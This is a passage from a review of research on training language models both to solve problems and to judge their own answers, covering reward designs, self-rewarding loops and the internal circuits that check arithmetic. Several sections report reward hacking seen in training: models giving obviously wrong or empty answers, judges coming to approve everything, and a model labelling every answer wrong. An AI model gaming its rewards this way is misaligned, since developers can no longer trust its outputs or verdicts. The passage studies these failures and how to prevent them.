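The second version outscored the first even in single attempts, with no selection among answers, by 2.9 and 2.7 points on two editions of LiveCodeBench and by 8.7 points on CodeContests. Training the first version for longer with fewer attempts per problem did not close the gap. These results are better evidence that practice at judging helps with solving than those from the second-order rollouts, because judging replaced half the solving attempts.

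Equal numbers of attempts still use slightly different amounts of computation, because a judge has to read two whole solutions. The version trained only on solving also wrote longer responses and hit the length limit more often in testing. The researchers gave every model another 2,000 tokens to finish, but some of the gap may still come from reasoning that was cut off. The largest gain, on CodeContests, was about 14 of 165 problems.

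Training the model to compare solutions in pairs also helped. A version trained to score solutions one at a time did about six points worse on CodeContests. When each version chose among 16 of its own solutions to LiveCodeBench problems, the one that compared pairs scored 53.9% and the other scored 47.4%. Solutions scored one at a time tend to get similarly high scores. On one problem, the model before this training gave full marks to 12 of its 16 solutions, although only four were correct.

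### Answering, criticising and correcting

Bao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing Distribution Shifts of LLM Self-Critique via On-Policy Self-Play Training*, trained two 7-billion-parameter models to answer a mathematics problem, criticise the answer and then correct it. They called the method SCOP. Each stage has its own reward:

- The first answer earns 1 if it is right.
- A critique earns the share of the corrections written after it that are right. It loses 1 if a set of rules detects invented content.
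- A right correction earns 1 plus a small bonus.

These rewards don't encourage the model to get its first answer wrong on purpose and then correct it, because a correct first answer earns an extra point whatever follows.

The researchers compared SCOP with a method called REFT, which rewards only right answers. The last two columns follow from their figures:

| Model and training | First answer right | Corrected answer right | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers kept |
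|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math, REFT | 51.9% | 53.4% | 15% | 89% |
| DeepSeek-Math, SCOP | 53.2% | 57.4% | 15% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5, REFT | 71.9% | 74.4% | 30% | 92% |
| Qwen2.5, SCOP | 71.3% | 76.6% | 41% | 91% |

SCOP mainly improved the models' revisions of their first answers. DeepSeek-Math changed fewer right answers to wrong ones, and Qwen2.5 corrected more wrong ones, while the accuracy of first answers changed by only about a point in either direction. Qwen2.5's first answers were more accurate before reinforcement learning (73.9%), but REFT lowered their accuracy almost as much as SCOP did, so the critique reward probably didn't cause the drop.

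The two methods used similar amounts of computation, with SCOP generating 7% more tokens per training step. The size of SCOP's advantage is less certain, because Bao and colleagues elsewhere report corrected scores of 60.4% and 78.6% for it on what appear to be the same problems, while the scores for all the other methods are unchanged.

### How a summed reward can favour a wrong answer

Joint training can also make a model worse at one of the tasks, for two reasons. The abilities may conflict, so that changes to the network that improve one damage the other. Or the reward may be flawed, so that the model can earn it by doing something the developers do not want. Correct labels do not prevent either problem. Developers can tell the two apart by changing how they assign rewards while keeping the model, problems and computation the same. If the model no longer gets worse at the task, the reward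 was the cause.

Qiu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Generation and Self-Verification for Vision-Language Models via Advantage Decoupled Preference Optimization*, ran this kind of test on models that read images as well as text. A model answered a question and then rated its answer from 0 to 1, with a high rating meaning that the answer was probably right. The simplest way to train both abilities is to add two rewards:

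total reward = R_a(y, y\*) + R_p(y, y\*, s)

Here y is the model's answer, y\* the reference answer and s the model's rating of y. R_a is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. R_p measures how well the rating ranks the answer within a group of attempts at the same question. For a right answer, R_p is the share of wrong answers in the group that have a lower rating. For a wrong answer, it is the share of right answers that have a higher rating.

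Suppose a model makes four attempts at a hard question, and in attempt D it gives an obviously wrong answer:

| Attempt | Answer | Rating | R_a | R_p | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | 0.5 | 1 | 1/3 | 1.33 |
| B | wrong | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | wrong | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | obviously wrong | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

D's total is above the average of 0.58, so training makes all of D more probable, including its obviously wrong answer. Only the low rating should be reinforced. Training also makes B and C less probable, even though both were serious attempts.

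Giving up earns a higher expected reward than a serious attempt whenever the chance of solving the problem plus the expected ranking reward from a serious attempt is less than 1. If the model's ratings are no better than guesses, the expected ranking reward is 0.5, so giving up is the better choice on every problem the model solves less than half the time. But if every attempt in the group is wrong, there is no right answer to compare with, and R_p is zero for all of them.

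Qiu and colleagues solved this by separating the rewards. They calculated how far each attempt's reward was above or below the group's average, separately for R_a and R_p. They then used token masks, lists of ones and zeros that mark which tokens each reward applies to, so that R_a affected only the reasoning and the answer, and R_p only the rating. In the example, D's answer would get a weight of −0.58 standard deviations and its rating +1.63, so training would discourage the bad answer and encourage the accurate rating.

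The table shows the accuracy of single answers under three kinds of training. Separation again measures how well the ratings distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and a value of 0.5 is chance level.

| Task | Accuracy, solving only | Accuracy, summed | Accuracy, separate | Separation, summed | Separation, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics with images | 62.2% | 61.5% | 62.4% | 0.504 | 0.522 |
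| Finding objects in images | 71.1% | 70.4% | 71.7% | 0.641 | 0.672 |
| Operating phone apps | 71.0% | 71.0% | 70.9% | 0.542 | 0.727 |

In these results, summing the rewards left solving accuracy at most 0.7 points below that of solving practice alone, although the researchers warn that it severely damages solving. Judging declined more, particularly on phone apps. Separating the rewards removed both losses, which suggests that a fault in the reward caused them.

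Although the masks separate the two rewards, both still change the same parameters. If learning to rate answers strongly interfered with learning to produce them, accuracy should therefore have fallen. It did not fall on the three tasks above, but it fell by one point on a harder set of questions from other subjects (48.7% to 47.7%). Rating practice did not clearly help with solving either. Its main benefit was in choosing among answers. With eight attempts at each mathematics problem, using the model's ratings to choose an answer gave a correct one 65.0% of the time, compared with 64.0% for a majority vote over the same answers.

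Rewarding each rating for agreeing with the label caused another problem. As the model improved, most answers were right, so a high rating nearly always earned the reward. Within 17 training steps, the model was giving almost every answer the top rating. The ranking reward avoids this because it depends only on comparisons between right and wrong answers.

### Empty solutions and safe scores

Singh and colleagues' method used separate objectives for solving and judging, but they found that the two could still undermine each other. If the judge is trained on two wrong solutions and both are empty, it can easily give them low scores and earn the full reward. The solver may then drift towards writing empty or trivial solutions, which keep the judge's task easy.

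This is harder to explain than the summed reward, because the solver never earns anything for an empty solution. The two tasks probably affect each other through their shared parameters. When all four solutions to a problem are wrong, the solver learns nothing from them, but the judge still can, and its updates also change the solver. If these updates make the solutions worse, the solving reward does not correct the decline on that problem.

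Singh and colleagues prevent this by training the judge only on pairs of solutions in which at least one is right. A model that stops solving problems then also loses the chance to earn rewards for judging. However, the judge gets no practice on problems that the solver always fails, and at least half of the solutions it sees are right, which could make it too lenient.

Yang and colleagues saw a similar collapse when they trained a model only on critiques of its own fresh answers. The model began to answer wrongly and to label every answer as wrong. They describe this as deliberate, but the model's answers may also have drifted, because they earned no reward in that experiment. Wrong answers had probably become the majority, since labelling every answer as wrong would earn only half of the rewards if right and wrong answers were equally common. Using a fixed set of answers prevented the collapse,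 and so did rewarding right answers as well as right verdicts.

A judge can also settle on a safe score. The basic reward is 1 − |v − y|, where v is the judge's score for a solution, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and y is 1 for a right solution and 0 for a wrong one. When a judge cannot tell whether a solution is right and both are equally likely, every score earns 0.5 on average. A score of 0.5 earns that every time, so the reward does not favour a definite verdict. Singh and colleagues therefore give no reward unless the score is within 0.2 of y. A score of 0.5 then earns nothing, while a guess of 0 or 1 still earns 0.5 on average. When the model judged solutions one at a time without this threshold, its ability to solve tasks collapsed as well.

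### Rewarding a critic for the solver's success

A critique is supposed to help someone fix an answer, so one way to train a critic is to reward it when the solver's next attempt is right. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, found that this reward does not teach a critic to tell right answers from wrong ones. They kept the solver fixed and trained a separate critic, so their experiments address whether judging answers may conflict with giving useful advice, but not whether it conflicts with solving.

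They first tried three rewards on school mathematics problems. One was given for a right final answer and another for improvement over the first answer. Both made the critic too cautious, so it tended to advise the solver to leave its answers alone. The two rewards differ only by whether the first answer was right, which the critic cannot influence, so it makes sense that they had the same effect. The third reward was 1 for repairing a wrong answer but only 0.2 for preserving a right one. It made the critic too aggressive, and the solver spoiled more right answers.

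For example, suppose that when the critic objects, the solver repairs 20% of its wrong answers and spoils 30% of its right ones, and that it keeps its answer when the critic doesn't object. If the reward is for a right final answer, objecting raises the expected reward only when the first answer has less than a 40% chance of being right. Under the third reward, the threshold is 77%. Changing the reward changes when the critic should object, but a critic that cannot tell right answers from wrong ones will object too often or too rarely in either case. In the experiments, each of the three rewards improved verdicts on either right or wrong answers and worsened verdicts on the other kind.

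The remedy has two stages. The critic first earns rewards only for right verdicts. It then earns rewards mainly for the solver's success, with a smaller reward for right verdicts and a penalty for moving too far from the first-stage critic. These are results for Qwen2.5-3B on competition mathematics:

| Critic's training | Solver's final accuracy | Right verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| No critic | 36.9% | – |
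| Imitating critiques | 44.2% | 66.5% |
| Rewarded for the solver's success (an earlier method, CTRL) | 46.1% | 69.3% |
| First stage only | 45.9% | 78.7% |
| Both stages | 48.6% | 82.8% |
| Both stages, but with no verdict reward or penalty in the second | 47.3% | 77.7% |

The last two rows are the most useful comparison because they differ only in how Xi and colleagues set up the second stage. As the model learned to give useful advice, its verdict accuracy fell slightly if the setup did nothing to protect it, but rose by about four points if the setup did. Judging answers and giving useful advice can therefore improve together, and the earlier failures came from the reward.

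### Proofs at a larger scale

These experiments all used fairly small models and tasks that a program can mark. *DeepSeekMath-V2* applied joint training to a much larger model and to written proofs, which have no final answer to look up. Mathematicians scored a set of proofs as 0 (fatally flawed), 0.5 (minor errors or gaps) or 1 (complete), and a judge model learned to predict those scores. Adding a second judge to check the first judge's critiques raised their average quality, as rated by the second judge, from 0.85 to 0.96, and the first judge's scores stayed as accurate as before.

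The judge then trained the solver. Before this training, a model that wrote a proof and assessed it in the same response tended to call the proof correct even when the separate judge easily found flaws. The researchers therefore rewarded the solver for honest assessment as well:

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × assessment score

The assessment score is high when the solver predicts the judge's score and names real faults. This is another summed reward, but its weights greatly reduce the incentive to give up. A complete proof with an accurate assessment earns 1, a flawed proof that the solver honestly scores as 0 earns 0.24, and a flawed proof that it calls complete earns nothing. If the solver's assessments of serious attempts earn half marks on average, submitting an obviously bad proof earns more than a serious attempt only when the solver's chance of a complete proof is below about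 16%. With equal weights, the threshold would be 50%. Unequal weights still leave some incentive to give up on the hardest problems. Separate rewards and token masks would remove that incentive.

Training alternated between judging and solving, the schedule that also worked best for Chen and colleagues. Each round trained the judge first, then trained the solver starting from that judge. The next round's judge started from a model that combined both abilities.

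The final model wrote, judged and revised its own proofs. For each competition problem, it began with 64 proofs and 64 assessments of each, then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds. Human experts marked the results. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. When it failed to solve a problem completely, it could usually identify the real faults in its proof. The researchers did not train a comparable model on solving alone, so the results show that one large model can become very good at both tasks, but not how much practising each task helped with the other.

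As the solver improved, its errors became harder for people to mark, so in the last two rounds the researchers replaced the experts' labels with automatic ones. The model assessed each new proof many times, then checked every fault it reported. A proof got a low score if enough assessments named faults that this check confirmed, and full marks if the check confirmed none. The researchers set aside unclear cases. In spot checks, the labels agreed well with experts' judgements. This matters because training can collapse when a model's own verdict is the reward.

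## Training a model on its own verdicts

In the last rounds of training for DeepSeekMath-V2, the model produced and checked its own labels, while people inspected samples. Other developers have made a model's own verdicts its main or only reward. The model answers a set of problems, judges its answers and trains on the verdicts, and then the new version does the same. This loop doesn't require an answer key, so developers can also use it on tasks that don't have one.

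*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) introduced the loop as a way to make models better at following instructions. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) describes one round of it in three steps:

1. The model writes several responses to each request.
2. The same model scores the responses, and a program pairs higher-scoring ones with lower-scoring ones.
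3. Training on these pairs produces the next version of the model.

The researchers hoped that each round would improve the model's judging as well as its answers, giving the next round better training data. Both improved in the original experiments, although the researchers expected the gains to level off eventually. *CREAM* (2024) reported that the gains could fade after several rounds in models with about 7 billion parameters, and suggested that errors in the model's scoring were building up.

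### Why the gains shrink

Training a model on its own verdicts depends on the generator-verifier gap. If the verdicts were no better than chance, the accepted answers would be no more likely to be right than the rejected ones, and training on them would teach the model nothing about which answers are right.

Suppose a model answers 100 problems, gets 50 right, and accepts 45 of the right answers and 25 of the wrong ones. If training made it produce only answers like the 70 it accepted, 64% would be right. If it still rejected half of the wrong answers, further rounds would raise that share to 76% and then 85%. But it has already accepted these errors once, and if it accepts them again, it will have nothing left to reject and the share will stay at 64%. Accepting the same errors repeatedly would explain why Song and colleagues saw the gap almost vanish within two or three rounds.

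A slowdown may have causes other than a poor judge. In *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026), a model trained on those of its answers that passed a program's check. The researchers measured how often at least one of eight attempts was right. Averaged over four independent training runs, the second round's gain was about a quarter of the first round's on easier problems (1.9 against 7.2) and about half on harder ones (2.8 against 5.1). Even a perfect checker can only select from answers the model already produces, so the model gets no examples for problems it never solves.

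### An equation for the gap

Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, tried to predict how far the loop can go. They measure a response's uncertainty as −ln(probability), where the probability is the model's own chance of writing that response. A response with a probability of one in ten has an uncertainty of 2.3, and one with a probability of one in a thousand has 6.9. They then define two averages over many problems:

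- The solver's uncertainty, U_s, is that of a single sampled response.
- The verifier's uncertainty, U_v, is that of a selected response. The model writes 16 responses and scores them, a program discards those with low scores, and the program keeps the one with the highest probability after adjusting for length.

The gap G is U_s − U_v. Borrowing from the idea of potential energy in physics, the researchers assume that the gap drives both quantities down:

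dU_s/dt = −α × (kG − b)

dU_v/dt = −β × (kG − b)

Here t is training time, and α, β, k and b are constants fitted to each experiment. α is larger than β, so the solver improves faster than the verifier and the gap closes exponentially. It need not close completely, because improvement stops when G reaches b/k. The solver's uncertainty ends at:

final U_s = initial U_s − α/(α − β) × (initial G − b/k)

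For example, if U_s starts at 60 and U_v at 40, with α = 0.3, β = 0.1, k = 1 and b = 0, the gap shrinks from 20 to 2.7 after ten rounds, and both uncertainties approach 30. If β were zero, the verifier would stay at 40 and the solver would stop there too. In this model, the solver can pass the verifier's starting point only because the verifier also improves.

Sun and colleagues trained small Phi and Llama models for ten rounds. Phi-4-mini's accuracy rose from 30.3% to 45.1% on competition mathematics and from 73.4% to 88.5% on school mathematics. Exponential curves fitted its uncertainties closely (R² above 0.9, where 1 is a perfect fit). Among one-billion-parameter models, uncertainty fell fastest in the one that started with the widest gap and slowest in one already trained with reinforcement learning.

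A close fit is weak evidence for the explanation, because many processes that level off look exponential over ten rounds. Predicting the final level from the first few rounds would be a harder test. The equation also implies, oddly, that a worse solver can end up better. If the solver in the example started at 80 instead of 60, with the verifier still at 40, the predicted limit would fall from 30 to 20. The constants would probably differ for such a model, so the equation can describe a training run but not compare models.

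### Confidence in place of correctness

Neither uncertainty depends on whether a response is right. The training also lowers U_v directly by making the selected responses more probable. A fall in uncertainty therefore shows that the training worked as designed, but not that the answers improved.

In most of the experiments, accuracy rose as uncertainty fell, with correlations stronger than −0.8. For Phi-3.5-mini on competition mathematics, however, the correlation was about +0.17. When this model and Phi-3-mini judged their answers to these problems as simply true or false, accuracy and uncertainty both fell after several rounds. Sun and colleagues suggest that the selected response was sometimes a wrong answer in which the model was confident. Falling uncertainty can therefore make training look successful while the model gets worse.

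*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a version of the loop with no separate verdict, in which the reward for a response is the logarithm of its probability. Training on this reward makes probable responses more probable. This helps when those responses are right, but it strengthens the error when the model favours a wrong answer. A related method rewards agreement with the model's most common answer. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, cites one in which the most common answer was wrong on 26% of the problems in MATH500 and 73% of those in AIME24.

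### A reward that rises as the judge gets worse

Using verdicts as the reward creates another danger when the same network writes and judges the answers. Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) studied this danger in *Soft-SVeRL*, using Cohere's Command R7B model and requests with several requirements.

Another model, DeepSeek-R1, turned each request into a checklist of yes-or-no questions. For the request "Write exactly three bullet points about Paris. Do not use the word 'travel'", one question might be whether the response has exactly three bullet points. The judge answered each question separately, and the reward depended on how many answers were yes. To check whether a higher reward meant better responses, the researchers tested the trained model on the 541 requests in IFEval, where a program marks the responses.

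Without safeguards, the measured reward rose, but the model's IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 training steps. Dash and colleagues call this always-yes collapse, because the judge comes to approve almost everything. Good and bad responses then earn the same reward, so the solver has nothing to learn from.

One of the two causes they give is correlated priors. The judge starts with the same tendencies as the solver and is likely to be most overconfident about the responses the solver produces most easily. Testing the judge on other texts could miss this weakness.

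The other is gradient coupling. Reinforcement learning changes the network's parameters in whatever direction raises the reward, and here the parameters determine the responses and the verdicts. If a share m of the requirements is met, then:

average reward = m × true positive rate + (1 − m) × false positive rate

Suppose the model meets 60% of the requirements, and the judge approves 90% of those met and 30% of those missed. The reward, which is the share of requirements the judge approves, is then 0.66. Meeting 70% of the requirements would raise it to 0.72. But if the model still met 60% and the judge approved 95% of those met and 60% of those missed, the reward would rise to 0.81 even though the responses were no better. A judge that approved everything would give a reward of 1.

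A separate experiment helps to tell the two causes apart. It used a frozen copy of the starting model as the judge, so the judge shared the solver's tendencies but training could not make it more lenient. After 200 steps, the solver scored 73.8%, almost the same as at the start. The starting model was therefore too weak a judge to improve the solver, but the score fell sharply only when training could change the judge. The comparison isn't exact, because the run that collapsed was twice as long.

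### Keeping the judge strict

Soft-SVeRL adds three safeguards. The judge votes several times on each question, which reduces random errors. The model is also trained to judge, using examples with known labels and its own recent responses, labelled by its own votes when these are clear enough. Finally, when a response as a whole fails the checklist, a penalty lowers the rate of yes votes on each question that got at least one.

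| Judge | Training steps | IFEval score |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 73.9% |
| The model itself, no safeguards | 400 | 55.1% |
| Frozen copy of the starting model | 200 | 73.8% |
| The model itself, labelled examples, 3 votes, strong penalty | 100 | 74.8% |
| The same with a weaker penalty | 100 | 75.6% |
| With practice on its own recent responses, 3 votes | 100 | 76.3% |
| With practice on its own recent responses, 8 votes | 100 | 77.0% |
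| GPT-OSS-20B | 200 | 82.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 200 | 84.0% |
| A program that checks the true requirements | 200 | 87.2% |

The safeguards turned a loss into a gain of up to 3.1 points. With a test of this size, differences of about a point between versions could be chance. The run lasted 100 steps, which doesn't show that the judge would stay strict for 400. The method also needs labelled examples and another model's checklists, so the model isn't learning entirely from itself.

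Separate judges worked much better, even though they made many mistakes. On the starting model's responses, GPT-OSS-20B approved 87% of the requirements that were met and 28% of those that were missed. Training against this judge for 500 steps raised the IFEval score to 84.2%. A judge with a fairly high error rate can evidently be useful, as long as the solver's training does not push the judge towards approval.

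### Training the judge along with the solver

Freezing the judge prevents it from becoming lenient, but leaves it facing answers from a solver that keeps changing. In a study from June 2026, Li, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap*, found that updating the judge worked better. They trained Qwen3 models on 14,000 mathematics problems without an answer key. The model wrote many answers to each problem, and the next step depended on how many of them agreed:

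- If at least 60% agreed, the most common answer became the label for training both solving and judging.
- If 40 to 60% agreed, it became the label for solving only.
- If fewer than 40% agreed, the model judged the five most common answers, eight times each. The label was the most common answer that more than half of its verdicts approved. If there was none, the model skipped the problem.

The researchers used the judge this way because it improved on a simple majority vote mainly when the answers were scattered. Its largest gain there was more than five points, and it gained almost nothing when the answers agreed.

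With Qwen3-4B, the solver scored 18.2% on AIME25 when training included judging and 9.8% when it did not. Without judging practice, the share of wrong verdicts rose above 35% as the solver improved. This fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that stronger solvers' errors are harder to catch. Part of the trained judge's advantage came from learning to give verdicts in the required format.

These results don't contradict the collapse in Soft-SVeRL. Li and colleagues rewarded the judge for agreeing with a label and penalised it more for accepting a wrong answer than for rejecting a right one. On problems where most answers agreed, the label came from a vote among solutions, so the judge could not earn more by approving everything. *CoVerRL* (2026) similarly combines a majority vote with a judge in the same network, and the judge discards solutions with flawed reasoning before they affect training.

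The judge's contribution is less clear. The full method also gave a small bonus to solutions of unusual length, to keep the solver from settling on one approach. Over five tests, Qwen3-4B averaged 42.3% with the full method, 37.0% without the bonus, and 35.8% without the bonus or the judge. The judge added only 1.2 points without the bonus, and scores on two of the five tests were slightly higher when the judge was removed. The judge may matter more when the bonus makes the solutions more varied, but no version had the bonus without a judge.

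### How close own verdicts come to true labels

Across six tests, Li and colleagues' method raised Qwen3-4B's score from 31.3% to 42.5%, compared with 45.6% after reinforcement learning with true labels. The gap was wider for Qwen3-8B, which scored 44.4% with their method and 50.6% with true labels.

Qi, Baby and colleagues, mostly at Google, measured this gap more directly in another June 2026 study, *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*. They used puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Suppose Ann says that Bob is a knave, and Bob says that they are both knights. Bob cannot be a knight, because Ann would then also be a knight and her statement would be false. So Bob is a knave, which makes Ann's statement true and Ann a knight.

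The models wrote eight answers to each puzzle and judged every answer 16 times. The researchers paired answers the models usually accepted with answers they usually rejected, leaving out answers with close votes, and trained the models to prefer the accepted ones. In another version, the models revised rejected answers using their own critiques, and each pair consisted of a rejected answer and an accepted revision. Training puzzles had two or three characters, and test puzzles had up to eight.

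| Model | Untrained | Own verdicts | Own verdicts and revisions | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 7.8% | 8.4% | 7.8% | 12.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 31.0% | 40.7% | 42.2% | 46.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 47.5% | 51.1% | 52.8% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.3% | 19.4% | 19.4% | 30.6% |

The 4B model did best when it trained on easier puzzles before harder ones, reaching 44.8% with its own verdicts and 53.3% with true labels. The 12B model came much closer to the score with true labels by revising its answers. However, the version with true labels did not use revision, so the near tie does not show that true labels add nothing.

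The loop failed with the 1B model because the model could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. It accepted 32% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. The 4B model was not much better at first, accepting 52% of right answers and 42% of wrong ones. After one round of training, those figures were 62% and 18%. The model had trained only on answers, not on judging, so practice at solving seems to have improved its judging. But the test covered only 100 answers, and its puzzles came from the training set, so the model may have recognised right answers it had learned there.

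Revision can introduce errors as well as correct them. In a sample of 100 answers by the 4B model, one round of revision corrected 27 of the 41 wrong answers and made 12 of the 59 right ones wrong. For the 1B model, corrections and new errors nearly cancelled out.

After three rounds of training on its own verdicts, the 4B model solved 44.1% of the puzzles on a single attempt, up from 31.0%. But the share it could solve at least once in 32 attempts barely changed, from 78.0% to 78.8%. The training had made the model more likely to solve puzzles it could already solve sometimes. By contrast, Li and colleagues increased the share of problems their models could solve within 16 attempts, perhaps because their training included a bonus for varied solutions.

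Gains were smaller outside the puzzles. After training on mathematics and science problems, many with no answer that a program can check, the 4B model rose only from 75.8% to 77.4% on MATH500. Qi and colleagues suspect that the model's verdicts were unreliable on such problems. The model also had less room to improve than on the puzzles.

### Which errors the loop can survive

According to Gupta and Joshi, whether wrong verdicts ruin the training depends mainly on whether the solver can learn to trigger them. Random errors scale the useful part of the reward by Youden's J, so they mostly slow learning. But if the judge reliably approves a certain kind of wrong answer, such as an empty one, training can make such answers more common until they take over.

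Even a wrong label can produce mostly correct rewards. Suppose a model gives ten wrong answers to a problem, and the most common one appears three times. Using it as the label wrongly rewards those three answers but correctly gives the other seven no reward. In one study in the survey, only 37% of the majority labels were right at the start of training, but 92% of the rewards were. This stops being true as the model's answers converge. In another study, reward accuracy fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps, while the reward kept rising.

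Such rewards have raised scores considerably in short runs on small sets of problems. In a study of longer training on large sets, every reward that came entirely from the model eventually led to collapse, by roughly 1,000 steps even in the most stable settings. The damage may not show in average scores. Across three models in another study, 21.6% of problems went from solved to unsolved and only 0.7% went the other way, while average accuracy stayed level or rose.

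A little outside information can prevent much of this. In one experiment, true labels for 20% of the problems stopped the collapse when the researchers chose those problems deliberately, but not when they chose them at random.

### Leaving the verdict to an outside checker

If an answer key or a program decides the reward, a model can learn to solve problems without being good at judging its own work. Chen and colleagues' smallest model, for example, improved at solving but not at judging its own answers. Training the solver cannot make an outside checker more lenient, although the solver may still find flaws in it.

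The model's own critiques can still be useful in this arrangement. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026), a trained judge comments on the solver's attempts, and the solver reads the comments before trying again. The reward depends only on a check of the answer, so a bad comment may waste an attempt but cannot earn a reward for a wrong answer. This method improved the solver by 30% beyond the level where ordinary RLVR had stalled.

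Checking a formal proof requires even less trust in the solver's judgement. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, in November 2026. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), so nobody has to rely on Claude's judgement of its own work.

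Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a model's most common answer was used as a training label only if it passed a proof check in Lean. One model trained this way averaged 35.40 over nine tests, compared with 35.56 when trained with true labels.

Lean checks only that a proof establishes the formal statement it was given, so someone has to check that this statement matches the original problem. Mathematicians can do this carefully for one famous conjecture, but for thousands of training problems a model has to do the translating, and its mistakes can let wrong answers through. When one system translated answers into Lean and then proved them, 84.5% of the answers it approved were right.

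## Evidence from inside the network

An outside checker such as Lean is separate from the model whose proof it checks. A model that checks its own answer may use the same parts of its network that produced the answer, or different ones. Researchers cannot tell which from the model's outputs alone, so some have examined the calculations inside models.

A language model passes every token through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers for the token, called activations, which encode what the network has computed so far. Components called attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens. A probe is a simple classifier used to predict something from the activations, such as whether an answer is right. A circuit is a small set of connections that reproduces a behaviour when researchers disable the rest of the network.

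Probes show only that information is present. To find out whether the model uses it, researchers change the activations and see whether the output changes. In patching, they replace activations from one run with those from another. In steering, they add a fixed list of numbers, called a direction, to the activations while the model writes.

### Sums that models can do but not check

*The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) compared the circuits that four models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters use to do sums and to check them. Each prompt contained a short word problem and a solution, such as "5 + 8 = 13. Thus, Jane has 13 apples", and the model had to say at once whether the reasoning was valid. The researchers put a wrong number in the equation, in the final sentence, or in both. All the sums had single-digit numbers and a result between 10 and 19.

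The table shows how often a model both rejected a faulty solution and accepted the correct version of it. Random guessing would score 25%, and accepting every solution would score zero.

| Model | Error in equation only | Error in final sentence only | Same error in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.5% | 59.0% | 12.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 99.0% | 98.5% | 3.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 87.7% | 86.4% | 12.3% |
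| Phi-3-Mini | 89.5% | 89.4% | 41.0% |

All four models completed the equation correctly every time, yet they usually accepted "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples". The mathematics model caught nearly every mismatch between the equation's result and the final answer, but almost no errors that appeared in both.

The researchers found the checking circuit using pairs of solutions, one faulty and one correct, that the model had judged correctly. They estimated how much each connection would shift the verdict if it carried activations from the faulty solution instead of the correct one. Starting with the most important, they added connections until these alone reproduced the full model's preference for "valid" or "invalid" to within 1%. This took 100 to 900 connections, less than 0.1% of the total.

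The circuits contained attention heads that compare digits, which Bertolazzi and colleagues call consistency heads. One such head in Qwen2.5-1.5B linked the digits of the equation's result to matching digits in the final sentence, whether or not the sum was right. The researchers replaced the attention patterns of two to six consistency heads with patterns from a prompt containing a mismatch, and made the new patterns more than three times as strong. All four models then caught many more repeated errors. This shows that the heads can control the verdict, but because the patterns were strengthened, it doesn't show how much the heads normally contribute to it.

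### Carrying the result to the check

The consistency heads are in the lower and middle layers, whereas the circuits that compute the sum are mostly in higher ones. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a probe could recover the correct result only from the higher layers. Information moves only upwards through the layers, so a check in layer 12 cannot use a result that first appears in layer 22, even at later tokens.

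Writing the result down removes this obstacle, because the written digits enter the network at the first layer as new tokens. This may be one reason judges that can reason before giving a verdict often solve the problem first. The models here had no chance to do so.

Bertolazzi and colleagues tested their explanation by copying the activations from layer 22 at the first digit of the written result and adding them to layer 1 at the second digit. At the first digit, the model is already predicting the second, so its upper layers contain the digit it would have written. The intervention adds this digit at the position of the wrong one. Qwen2.5-1.5B's score on repeated errors rose from about 12% to about 93%, and its score on errors in the equation alone did not fall markedly.

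The other Qwen model and Phi-3-Mini also improved a lot, but Llama improved only modestly. The researchers attribute Llama's smaller gain to the simplicity of their method. Moving a predicted second digit may also suit Llama less well, because it stores a two-digit number as one token.

The timing explanation is incomplete. It fits Phi-3-Mini, which had some information about the result in its middle layers and caught more repeated errors than any other model. But Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B also had some information there and caught the fewest, so a model may have the result in time and still not use it.

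Separate circuits explain how a model can solve problems whose answers it fails to judge correctly. They could also explain how training changes one ability without changing the other. They are compatible with Chen and colleagues' finding that practice at judging improved solving, because both circuits belong to the same network and training can change parts they share.

Circuits are also incomplete descriptions of the network. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tested several circuits for identifying which of two people in a sentence received something. When the rest of the network was disabled in one common way, the circuits made the same choice as the full model on at least 97% of the prompts the model got right, but on only 11 to 42% of those it got wrong. Bertolazzi and colleagues also built their circuits from successes, so these may omit part of what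 causes failures. Their tests on repeated errors reduce this concern, because the explanation predicted those failures.

The task is a greater limitation. Comparing two numbers on the page is enough to catch a mismatch, but most errors in a long proof can't be found that way. *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model* (2025), a study of a model that reasons at length, has the same limitation. It reports that disabling as few as three attention heads could stop the model from verifying its answers, and that a DeepSeek-R1 model has similar components. The task was CountDown, in which the solver combines numbers to reach a target. Since the prompt states the target, the model only has to compare its result with that number. The researchers warn that checks based on general knowledge may work differently.

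### A partly separate signal in a larger model

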